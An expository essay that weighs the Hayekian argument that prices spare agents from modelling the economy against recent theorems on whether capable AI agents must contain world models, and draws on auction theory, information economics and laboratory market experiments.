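- Tastes are *convex*. Roughly, people like mixtures at least as much as extremes. In production, convexity means roughly that there are no fixed costs, indivisible units or gains from scale.
- Nobody packs two numbers into one. One could otherwise send 0.12 and 0.34 as 0.1324 by alternating their digits, and any count of numbers would be meaningless. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, compared several ways of making such counts precise and found that the theorem is true under some and false under others, though it holds under the one he considers best.
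- The count is for checking a plan, which may be easier than finding one. Somebody announces a price of $15 and the quantities 15, 30 and 15, and each supplier says yes or no by looking at its own k.

The original results cover only trade, but *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends them to convex economies with production, such as the one with the three suppliers.

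For the Hayekian reply, these theorems quantify how little an agent must learn about everyone else, but they don't limit how much it must know about itself. The example assumed that A's knowledge of its own plant was a single number, whereas a real wire mill's local knowledge would be far more extensive.

### Two plants and a start-up cost

Now suppose the factory needs 10 castings and two plants could make them. Each plant can make up to 10 and costs $100 to start up, then almost nothing per casting. The cheapest plan is to run only one plant, for about $100.

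At any price below $10 a casting, a plant that opened would lose money, so both stay shut and the factory gets nothing. At any price above $10, both plants profit by opening, and the factory gets 20 castings, which cost the plants $200 to make. At exactly $10, each plant breaks even whether or not it opens, so one, both or neither may open. No single price therefore ensures that exactly one plant opens. If the factory needs only 5 castings, no price will lead the plants to offer that number, because even at $10 each plant will make either 10 or none.

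Adjusting the price by trial and error fails here too. A price of $9.99 leaves a shortage of 10 castings and a price of $10.01 leaves a glut of 10, and further adjustment never finds a price that brings supply and demand into balance.

The start-up cost breaks convexity, because the first casting costs $100 and the rest cost nearly nothing. Such costs are common in real economies. But only one kind of price fails here, and it doesn't follow that anybody needs a model of the economy. The factory can ask each plant for a quote on the whole job, get two quotes of $100, and toss a coin. The market interface is still very narrow, consisting of two numbers and a contract.

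In general, however, an exactly efficient outcome can require infinitely many numbers when convexity fails. The economist Xavier Calsamiglia proved this in 1977 for increasing returns, where each unit costs less than the one before. Tian (2004), in *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms*, showed that finitely many numbers are enough to realize the efficient allocations if goods sell at the cost of one more unit and separate transfers cover the losses. In the casting example, the price would be close to zero and a plant would receive $100 to open. Efficient plans satisfy Tian's rule, but wasteful plans can too. If both plants opened and made 5 castings each, the next casting would still cost almost nothing at either.

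Accepting a nearly efficient outcome also reduces the communication needed. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, return to Calsamiglia's problem and divide the good into small units, with people reporting rounded values. Under a mild condition on how smoothly values change, this gets arbitrarily close to the best outcome with a modest number of bits.

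### When every package needs its own price

Prices also get complicated when the value of one item depends on having another. Suppose a mill rents out its furnace on Monday and Tuesday. Buyer X has a long job that needs both days and is worth $3,000. Buyer Y has a short job that can run on either day and is worth $2,000. The best plan is to give X both days. But if each day has its own price, both prices must be at least $2,000 to keep Y away, so X would have to pay at least $4,000 for a job worth $3,000. The prices that support the best plan are set for packages and differ by buyer. For example, the mill could charge X $2,500 for both days and ask Y for $2,100 for either one.

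Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that finds the allocation with the greatest total value must also reveal prices that support it, even if its designers never meant to use prices and everyone reports truthfully. For example, suppose two buyers, X and Y, want one item, and the messages so far prove that it should go to Y. Then the lowest value Y could have, given Y's reports, is at least as high as the highest value X could have, given X's reports. Any number between those two is a price at which Y would buy and X would not.

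Prices are indispensable in this setting, which seems to support Hayek, but Nisan and Segal also show how many prices may be needed. Two furnace days make three packages, ten items make 1,023, and 40 items make more than a trillion. If buyers might value the packages in any way, a procedure that always finds the best allocation has to reveal at least one price for every package, which is as much information as one buyer's complete list of values. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't solve the problem in general. With two bidders and 40 items, any procedure that guarantees more than selling everything as one lot needs at least 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal translate into 164 years of continuous typing.

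Two AI systems on a gigabit connection could exchange 138 billion bits in a little over two minutes, so typing speed is not much of an obstacle for software. The larger obstacle is how quickly the bound grows with the number of items. For 100 items it is about 10²⁹ bits, which would take around three billion years to send at a trillion bits a second. Faster thinking would not remove this limit, because it is a limit on communication. Nisan and Segal consider communication a more severe bottleneck in practice than computing, since computers could already solve auctions with hundreds of items once the bids were in.

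The bound is for the worst case over buyers' possible preferences. A buyer whose values follow a short rule could send just that rule. If the items are *substitutes* in the strict sense (roughly, a higher price for one never makes a buyer want less of another), one price per item is enough. If the items are identical, finding a nearly efficient allocation takes little more communication than announcing who gets what. Nisan and Segal caution that their result does not make real package auctions useless, and they ask auction designers to state which kinds of preferences their designs work for.

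### What the price omits

Suppose that in the example of the three suppliers, before the breakdown, B's plant discharges waste that does $6 of damage to a fishery for every spool. At a price of $10, B makes 20 spools and the fishery loses $120, so the true cost of the 60 spools is $420. If A and B made 12 each and C made 36, production would cost $324 and the damage would be $72, for a lower total of $396.

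The price of $10 omits the damage, so B has no reason to make less. B is doing its job perfectly by the factory's standard, and nothing in its local knowledge or in the price indicates that a fishery exists. An AI system running the plant would be in the same position. A charge of $6 on each of B's spools would fix this. The price would rise to $12, B would keep $6 a spool and make 12 spools, and each supplier would again need only the price, its own k and, in B's case, the charge. But to set the charge at $6, an official would have to know about the fishery, which is the kind of knowledge the price had saved everyone from needing.

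This is why Maskin restricts Hayek's claim about information to settings without significant externalities, and in particular without *public goods*, such as flood barriers, which protect people whether or not they paid. Hayek accepted that markets cannot supply such goods. Prices can still work in theory, but according to Segal, the efficient amount of a public good requires a separate price for each person, matched to what a little more of it is worth to them. Households would then have a reason to understate how much the barrier is worth to them. Economists have designed payments that remove this incentive by charging each person for the effect of their report on everybody else, but a central office then has to collect the reports.

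### Suppliers large enough to move the price

So far we have assumed that each supplier is a *price taker*, an agent that treats the price as beyond its control because it is too small to move it on its own. This is a strange assumption when there are only three suppliers.

In the original example, with C's k at 3, C makes 30 spools at $10 each and earns $150 after costs. Suppose C knows that A and B together offer three spools for each dollar of the price, and that the factory will buy 60 whatever happens. If C makes q spools, the price has to be (60 − q)/3 dollars for A and B to supply the rest. C's profit is then 20q − q²/2, which is highest at 20 spools. So C withholds 10 spools, the price rises to $13.33, and C earns $200. The factory now pays $800 instead of $600, and the cost of making the wire rises from $300 to $333, because A and B are making spools that C could have made more cheaply.

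For this, C needed to predict how others would respond to its actions, which it couldn't do from the price or its own k. Such a prediction is a small world model in the sense used here. C needed to know that its rivals' response was three spools per dollar and that the factory's demand was fixed, but it didn't need to know anything about mines or interest rates. The model has to grow if A and B are also strategic, because then each of the three has to predict what the others predict.

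Such a model quickly loses value as the market grows. Suppose there are ten suppliers like A, ten like B and ten like C, and the factory needs 600 spools. The price is $10 again, and a supplier like C still earns $150 by taking it as given. If it alone works out the best amount to withhold, it makes about 28.6 spools, the price rises by two and a half cents, and it earns $150.38, so the model is worth 38 cents a week instead of $50.

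Maskin reports that Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that in an economy of very many small traders, any system that is both efficient and in line with people's own interests must produce the same trades as a market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its account of that year's economics prize, cites work showing that auctions in which both buyers and sellers bid combine privately held information more efficiently as the number of traders grows. Groves and Hart's *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand* studies a team of firms that share a limited resource. Each firm sends one demand, calculated from local information alone, and gets what it asks for until the resource runs out. As the number of firms grows, output per firm approaches what a complete exchange of information would achieve.

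Where a few large agents remain, an outsider needs a lot of knowledge to undo their influence. Lerner had suggested that a state agency might trade against them, which he called "counterspeculation". Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, complained that Lerner never made clear how the agency would do this. In the wire market, the agency would have to know that the price should be $10. To work that out, it would need C's k, which C has an incentive to misstate.

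### Why prices can't reveal everything

Each supplier knew their own k without effort, but some facts cost money to learn. If a trader pays $10,000 for a study of next year's copper output from Chile's mines and buys copper based on its findings, the price goes up, and everyone who sees the price learns something from the study for free.

Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one whose return is the sum of two parts. Anyone can learn one part by paying a fixed cost, and nobody can learn the other in advance. Traders who pay trade on what they learn. The rest can only partly infer it from the price, because the supply of the risky asset also varies at random. When the price is high, an uninformed trader can't tell whether the informed traders have good news or the asset is scarce.

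Without this random variation, the price would reveal everything the informed traders know, and each of them would do better to stop paying for information and read the price instead. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing, and somebody would profit from buying the information again. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that the market has no equilibrium in this case, provided the information is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it.

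With random supply, there is an equilibrium. Traders keep switching between being informed and uninformed until both groups do equally well on average, with the informed earning just enough more from trading to cover the cost of their information.

In equilibrium, if some traders buy the information and others don't, the price fails to reveal a share (e^(2ac) − 1)/n of the learnable variation in the return. Here c is the cost of the information, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the ratio of learnable to unlearnable variation in the return. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, this share is about 10.5%. If the information becomes ten times cheaper, the share falls to about 1%. More randomness in supply doesn't change the share, because just enough additional traders buy the information to offset it.

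If AI makes research cheaper for everyone, prices carry more information, and a trader who looks only at the price loses less by doing so. The model assumes that all traders face the same cost, but its logic suggests that if just one trader could learn for $100 what costs others $10,000, that trader would keep most of the difference, because the price would still reflect what it costs the others to learn.

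Grossman and Stiglitz also conclude that there cannot be a separate contract for every possible future, which limits how much futures markets can help the Hayekian reply. Each new market gives traders another price to learn from. Once the prices together reveal everything, people no longer have different beliefs to trade on, and the market that revealed the last piece of information may close for lack of trade.

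### Matching the market and beating it

Matching the market means making the best decisions one can at the going price, as A does in the wire market by making 15 spools at $15. Beating the market means profiting from something the price doesn't yet reflect, as the trader who has read the study of Chilean mines does. The results of Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter, and Jordan are about matching the market. They describe people who take the price as given and so have no use for knowledge of the rest of the economy. Grossman and Stiglitz study beating the market, where the price by construction doesn't carry enough information.

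The argument that capable AI must model the whole world is about what it takes to excel. For people who trade for a living, and for the few who learn first of the tin shortage in Hayek's example, excelling means beating the market.

A supplier, like Hayek's shipper, can instead excel by running its own business unusually well. At $10 a spool, A earns $50, B earns $100 and C earns $150. All three know equally little about the outside world, and C earns the most because its k is highest. For a supplier that excels this way, the price remains a sufficient guide to everything outside the business, as long as the supplier is small and the price doesn't change over the period its decision covers.

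Even in trading, beating the market takes less knowledge than the argument claims. The informed trader in Grossman and Stiglitz's model has bought one fact about one asset. To conclude that the trader would go on to model nearly everything, one must also assume that each further fact is worth more than it costs. Their reasoning gives some reason to doubt this, because a fact loses value as other traders learn it and the price comes to reflect it. This loss of value is least likely to stop a trader who can learn facts at a much lower cost than everyone else.

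## Theorems on what a capable agent must know

Hurwicz and his successors asked how few numbers an agent needs from everyone else, given that it responds well to prices. Computer scientists have recently worked in the opposite direction, starting from how well an agent performs and working out what it must know to perform that well.

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that people usually summarize as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than this summary, because a regulator that does the same thing in every situation can count as a "model" under it. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps looking around can do without one. His view resembles the Hayekian reply, in which an agent checks prices instead of a camera.

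Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment in the proof consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every s, a and s′. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

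The simplest goal is to reach some state, or to take some action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed sequence, and a goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair is difficult, finding the engineer is the better choice, so the robot has to judge how likely each option is to work.

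The theorems measure competence by a failure rate, δ, relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must reach it at least 60% of the time. The agent must meet this standard on every goal up to some depth n, which corresponds to its planning depth.

The proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the current state in full. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as bankruptcy.

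### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

Suppose the factory's buyer can order copper wire from a supplier that delivers within nine days 70% of the time. An experimenter can test whether the buyer knows this by giving it an either-or goal. The buyer must place ten of these orders, but before placing any, it must use its first action to commit to one of two results, either "at most r orders arrive on time" or "more than r orders arrive on time".

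The best choice depends on r. The chance that at most six of ten orders arrive on time is 35%, so when r = 6, a buyer that knows the supplier will commit to more than six. The chance that at most seven arrive on time is 62%, so when r = 7, it will commit to at most seven. As the experimenter raises r from 0 to 10, the buyer switches from "more than r" to "at most r" at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7 out of 10 for the supplier's reliability. The experimenter gets this estimate without seeing any deliveries or looking inside the buyer.

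A less competent buyer's choices give a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.4, the buyer may pick the worse side whenever that side is at least 60% as likely as the better one. At r = 7 the chances are 38% and 62%, so either choice is acceptable. At r = 6 and r = 8 the worse side is too unlikely, so the buyer must pick the better one. The buyer therefore switches at r = 7 or r = 8, and the experimenter's estimate is 0.7 or 0.8.

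Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each trial uses two sub-goals (get into the state and take the action, then get the outcome), and the opening choice uses one more, so a goal of depth 51 contains 25 trials. The bound for P = 0.5 looks like this:

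| Depth n | Trials | Error bound, δ = 0 | Error bound, δ = 0.5 | Error bound, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The 0.10 at depth 51 is also the standard deviation of the share of heads in 25 coin tosses. An agent that can judge long runs of an uncertain event must know the event's probability about as well as someone who has watched a run of that length. The last column shows that even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model, if it achieves that rate on very long goals.

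The bound is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01 at depth 51 with no failures, the bound is 0.02, so the agent could believe that the event never happens. A buyer could satisfy the theorem at that depth without knowing that a supplier sometimes goes bankrupt.

### Short horizons and an experiment

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that other methods can fail there too, because the behavior of an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities. A buyer who wants a delivery next week only has to know which supplier is most likely to deliver, and makes the same choice whether the best two suppliers deliver 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%.

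They also tested how much the theorem depends on its strict standard of competence. They trained agents on records of random wandering in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and made the agents more capable by giving them longer records. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the bound guaranteed nothing about any of them. But a simplified version of the questioning still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents became able to handle deeper goals, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem.

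That is encouraging for the theorem's relevance to real systems, although an environment with 20 states is tiny. Harwood and colleagues object instead that the goals in the proof seem unnatural. A buyer that has learned to buy well may be very bad at arranging for at most six of ten orders to arrive on time, since nobody would want that. Richens and colleagues partly answer this by noting that their proof needs only a small set of such goals, and that other sets would probably work too.

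The theorem concerns information in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense.

### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often randomize and rarely see their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

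The result applies to a randomizing agent only if its failure rate is below one half, because an agent that knows nothing can succeed at least half as often as the best agent by tossing a coin on every either-or goal. The error bound is also looser. With P = 0.5, 25 trials and no failures, it is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 in the original theorem.

The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. Only the agent's first choice takes skill, and for that it needs the probability. The agent may reach the goal without ever noticing. Cifuentes thinks penalizing delay might make the result false.

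How the goals refer to the environment matters most for a buyer. Cifuentes defines the goals over the environment's true states, including those the agent cannot see. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the hidden probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which ones, if any, it would still need.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes a different assumption by requiring the agent to do well only on average over a chosen set of prediction tasks, each a bet on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Such an agent must mostly pick the right side of bets that aren't close to even. Its memory must also distinguish any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

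Yes-or-no bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because a buyer will bet on punctual delivery whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi recovers the probability by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with odds of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A buyer that knows the chance of punctual delivery is 70% will bet on the delivery rather than enter any of the seven lotteries with the lowest odds.

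Nayebi concludes that, in general, an agent needs whatever structure its tasks test. No theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that none of its goals test.

### The environment of a copper buyer

The theorems leave the choice of states to whoever applies them. A small example for the buyer might have two copper prices, $10,000 and $11,000 a tonne, three stock levels, and a weekly choice between ordering and waiting. That makes six states, and a full model has 60 independent probabilities. If the buyer is a price taker, most of them follow from a few facts: how often each price changes to the other, how fast production uses up copper, and how reliably orders arrive.

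A buyer that can reach deep goals in this environment must know, for example, that a high price lasts into the following week nine times out of ten, but it doesn't have to know that copper comes from mines. A larger buyer, like the wire supplier that raised the price by holding back spools, must also know how the price responds to its own orders, which is still a fact about the market interface.

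If the list of states includes mine strikes and cabinet meetings, and the agent can reach deep goals involving them, the same theorem implies that it has a model of mines and cabinets. So the theorem supports the whole-world modeling argument for an agent that can reach nearly any goal anywhere. It doesn't support the version about excelling at "any real-world task", because it doesn't show that competence at one task implies competence at all the others.

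In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes a world from an environment. A world, such as the physical world, contains many environments (homes, restaurants, offices) that share some structure, and a generalist agent needs knowledge that carries over from one to another. But Zhu writes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

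The theorem depends on what the agent could do if asked, not on its current job. This makes the by-product reading of the claim more precise. A general-purpose model that could plan a political campaign still knows a good deal about politics after a factory assigns it to manage copper.

### One goal, few actions

An agent built for a single purpose needs to know less, and Harwood and colleagues have calculated how much less. They consider an environment with n states and m actions whose probabilities are completely unknown. Seeing a policy that is optimal for one reward gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about this environment, for any reward that is not the same in every state.

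A policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. Swapping the labels of the actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

This comes to about 46 bits for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment. A full model of that environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, each of which could take many bits to write down. An agent that is perfect at one thing can therefore know almost nothing else about its environment, let alone the world.

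Limiting the actions has a similar effect. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues (2026) prove a partial version of the 2025 theorem. An *affordance* is an action that will have its intended result in a given state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot's hand when the block is beside it, but not when the block is across the room. An agent that plans well over its affordances must have an accurate model of what those actions do, but the theorem doesn't require it to model other actions.

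They also found that the narrower model can be better for planning. Suppose only one sequence of six actions solves a task. A planner that tries random sequences drawn from 50 possible actions needs about 15.6 billion attempts on average, while one that considers only 5 actions needs 15,625. In their experiments, a language model predicted what would happen as a simulated robot arm rearranged blocks. With three blocks and a budget of four simulations, a search over all actions never found a rewarding state, while a search over only the actions the language model listed as feasible found one in 2.75 simulations on average.

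They averaged these results over only four runs, and the search failed badly when the list of feasible actions was wrong, even with a perfect simulator. A planner that keeps to the list will never succeed if the list omits an action the task requires, so Khetarpal and colleagues also give unlisted actions a small chance of being chosen.

A buyer confined to a market interface has to know what follows from placing an order or signing a contract. It doesn't have to know what would follow from telephoning a minister. (An AI system with an email account and a browser has many more actions available.)

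The model can be smaller still if it only has to cover situations that the agent's own behavior produces. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) constructs an example in which a complete predictive model of the environment needs infinitely many states, but a model restricted to the situations that arise under a particular controller is finite.

### When the price hides its cause

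In the six-state environment, any two weeks with the same price and stock have the same prospects. This often fails for real prices, because their causes differ in how long they last.

The motor factory's redesign is a case of this. With copper at $11,000 a tonne, the redesign earns the factory $3,000 if a building boom keeps the price there all year, but loses $750 if the cause is the three-month strike. The buyer sees the same price either way, but the best action depends on the cause.

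A buyer that always redesigns loses $750 in the strike, and one that never does forgoes $3,000 in the boom. Redesigning with a probability of 80% brings the expected loss to $600 in either case, and no policy that ignores the difference between the strike and the boom can guarantee a smaller expected loss in both.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove the general version. An agent faces one of several hidden conditions, called domains, and sees only its own history. If two domains require different actions in the same observed state, and the wrong action reduces performance enough, then any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them.

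The theorems also show when an agent may ignore the difference between two domains. It may do so if they are *control-equivalent*, meaning that the same actions are nearly optimal in both for every relevant goal, even if the domains work quite differently underneath. This gives a fairly exact test of Hayek's claim that it doesn't matter which of two causes has made tin scarcer. The claim holds if the causes are control-equivalent, like a strike in Chile and a flood in Peru that each last three months. A strike and a building boom are not control-equivalent for any decision that takes a year to pay off.

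*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) gives a related definition at the level of individual variables. A set of variables is sufficient for a task if, given those variables and the action, the rest of the state adds nothing to a prediction of the reward. The set is minimal if removing any variable makes it insufficient. For the redesign, a sufficient set must include something about how long the price will last, but it need not include a variable for the strike.

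So the buyer needs very little more information, perhaps a single bit for "temporary" or "lasting", but getting it is harder. If strikes make prices jump and booms make them creep up, the buyer can infer the answer from its own records. If a futures market exists, the buyer can look at the price for next autumn. If neither helps, a buyer confined to the interface can't match the theorem's benchmark, which is the best an agent could do if it knew the domain. A rival that reads the news from Chile can match it, though its advantage here is small.

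### Predictions in place of a wider model

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) contains the closest formal counterpart of a price in this literature. In its example, a waiter needs to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it. Under the paper's method, *influence-based abstraction*, the agent models a small local part of the environment in full and gets only predictions of how the rest will affect that part.

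A Mars rover example illustrates this. A satellite may plan a route for the rover, but this uses computing time and battery power that it might otherwise spend on other rovers. The rover's local model includes its own position and whether it has received a plan, but not the satellite's battery or other clients. The rover needs a table of the probability, at each future step, that a plan will arrive if none has arrived yet. A plan stays once it arrives, so the only history the rover has to remember is whether and when one arrived.

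The same can be done for copper. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all jumps to $11,000 come from strikes, which end with a probability of one third each month, and half from booms, which don't end within the period that matters. A high price that has already lasted a while is less likely to be due to a strike, so the buyer's table looks like this:

| Months the price has already stayed high | Chance that it falls next month |
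|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 8% |

A buyer with this table and a calendar doesn't need the concept of a strike to plan exactly as well as one that keeps both explanations in mind and updates their probabilities each month. A price of $11,000 alone is not enough, because the predictions also depend on how long the price has been high.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the local planner loses nothing under certain conditions. The local part must contain everything that directly affects the agent's observations and rewards. The predictions must cover every future step and depend on enough of the local history, which may include the agent's own actions. The other agents must follow fixed rules, which can be complicated and can include learning from experience. But if the suppliers respond to the buyer's new plan by adopting different rules, somebody has to work out the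 table again.

"Loses nothing" is also relative to a planner that has a model of the whole system but receives the same observations. Oliehoek and colleagues leave out hidden variables without loss, but warn that leaving out observations would generally cause some loss. For example, a buyer that hears on the radio that the miners have settled will do better than the table.

Oliehoek and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove the work of producing the predictions. To compute the copper table, someone had to know what share of price jumps come from strikes and how long strikes last. In general, the calculation covers all the hidden variables and everything the other agents might have seen and done. With 2 actions and 10 possible observations at each step, a single other agent has about 4 quadrillion possible histories after 12 steps. The proofs also assume that the model of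 the full system is known in advance. If the buyer has to do this calculation itself, it needs a wide model while planning, even if it can forget that model afterwards.

Approximate predictions can be much easier to make. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) derives conditions under which an agent with imperfect predictions still loses little value, and shows that neural networks trained in a standard way are well suited to learning such predictions. The buyer could estimate its table by counting how past price jumps ended, without working out why they ended that way.

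Counting works only as long as the outside keeps behaving as it did. If Chile bans strikes, a table built from old episodes is wrong, and an agent relying on it can't detect the error until it sees the prices. Knowledge of causes is hard to replace when the environment changes like this. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. An agent that only has to reach new goals in an unchanged environment needs to know less. For instance, it can know how copper and aluminium prices move from month to month without knowing whether one drives the other within the month.

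A buyer that expects upheavals therefore has a reason to want a wider model, or access to somebody else's. The factory might pay a forecasting firm for a new table whenever the rules change, in which case the firm, rather than the factory, would have the wide model.

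## Studies of markets in the laboratory and in the field

Experimental economists work in the opposite order from the theorems about agents. They fix what each trader knows, let trading begin, and measure how close the result comes to the best possible.

### Cards and shouted prices

Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, began running market experiments with his students in 1955. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith 1962) describes how he split a class at random into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer got a card with the highest price they could pay for one unit, and each seller got a card with the lowest price they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, anyone could raise a hand and call out a price, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Traders who made a deal left the market until the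 next round, when everyone started again with the same card. Economists call this a *double auction* because buyers and sellers both name prices.

In the first of these markets, the cards on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The total gain is largest, at $7.50, when the six buyers with the highest cards trade with the six sellers with the lowest. A price of $2.00 achieves this. Smith noted that every buyer could instead trade with the seller who held the same number, which would produce eleven trades and no gain. A market's *efficiency* is the gain its traders achieve as a share of the largest possible gain, so it would be 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

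The average price was $1.80 in the first round and $2.03 in the fifth. Smith varied the cards and rules in later markets:

| Market | Predicted price | Average price, first round | Average price, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' and sellers' cards spread evenly | $2.00 | $1.80 | $2.03 |
| Graduate class in economic theory | $3.125 | $3.12 | $3.12 |
| All sellers would accept $4 or less | $10.75 | $5.29 | $10.90 |
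| Every seller's card says $3.10 | $3.10 | $3.53 | $3.32 |
| Only sellers may name prices | $2.25 | $2.50 | $2.12 |

In the fourth market, a seller gained nothing by trading at the predicted price, and the sellers held out for more. Smith repeated this market with real money, including a few cents for making any trade, and by the third round every deal was at $3.10. In the last market, five buyers paid about $2.75 early in the first round, and then the price fell to $2.00. Those buyers refused high offers from then on, which kept prices too low. Prices moved back toward $2.25 once Smith let buyers name prices too. So a small change in the trading rules can matter as much as what the traders know.

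Smith returned to these results in a 1982 paper, reprinted as Smith (1991), *Markets as Economizers of Information*, to test what he called the Hayek hypothesis. Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, describe this as the claim that traders can realize the gains from trade with scattered private information, without a central director and without being price takers. Smith reviewed the laboratory evidence and found strong support. In his Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (Smith 2002), he added that three or four buyers and as many sellers are enough in a wide range of settings.

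This is consistent with the example of the three wire suppliers, in which one profited by holding back spools, because the factory there bought 60 spools at any price and the supplier knew exactly how its rivals would respond. Laboratory traders have neither advantage unless the experimenter gives it to them. In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, Kimbrough and Smyth gave some traders market power and found that prices consistently moved away from the competitive level. Telling the traders everyone's values and costs did not have this effect on its own.

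Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also report on markets that the economist John List ran outside the laboratory, at a sports memorabilia convention. Twelve dealers sold from their own tables to twelve visitors, who walked around and haggled. Average efficiency over 90 sessions was 90%, rising to 95% in the third to fifth rounds. Among children under 13 it was 69%, though children who traded often in everyday life reached 89%. More experience did not always raise efficiency, which was 93% with experienced buyers and inexperienced sellers but 82% when both sides were experienced. However, List ran each combination of experienced and inexperienced traders only once.

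These experiments support the Hayekian reply only in showing that a group of traders can get most of the available gains when each knows only their own card and the prices they hear. The experimenter, however, supplies each trader's local knowledge by printing it on the card. Hayek thought people find out what things are worth to them partly by competing, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues acknowledge that Smith's design leaves this out. Smith gives an example of such a discovery. After the United States deregulated airline routes, airlines reorganized around hubs because passengers turned out to want frequent departures more than nonstop flights, which neither the airlines nor the passengers had known.

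Outside events such as strikes and elections also cannot change what is written on a trader's card in these markets, so the experiments cannot test whether a trader with a wider model of the world would have done better.

### Programs that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero Intelligence Traders*, tested how much of this success depends on the traders' skill by replacing the people with programs that had no memory or strategy. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had twelve traders, and the programs named whole-number prices between 1 and 200 at random. One type could name any of these prices, while the other never bid more than the good was worth to it or asked for less than its own cost.

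Gode and Sunder tested these programs and a group of business students in markets with five patterns of supply and demand. The students reached efficiencies close to 99%, as did the programs that were barred from trading at a loss. The programs without this limit reached about 90% at best.

Random bidding works so well because the buyer programs that gain most from trading tend to trade first, although they are not designed to produce that order. A program that values the good at 150 bids at random between 1 and 150, so 34% of its bids are 100 or more. For a program that values the good at 101, the share is only 2%.

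Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object to how Gode and Sunder interpreted their result. Gode and Sunder treated the limit on bids as a budget that the market enforces, and credited the market's rules with the result. But a market organizer doesn't know what the good is worth to a buyer and has no reason to stop a buyer from bringing more money than that. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the limit is part of the trader's own rationality. A program with this limit has its own value for the good, which in Hayek's terms is a little local knowledge, and uses it to turn down losing trades. Efficiency falls noticeably without the limit.

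The prices were also much worse than the efficiency figures suggest. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a round was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that even the average price can be far from the competitive one when supply and demand are lopsided.

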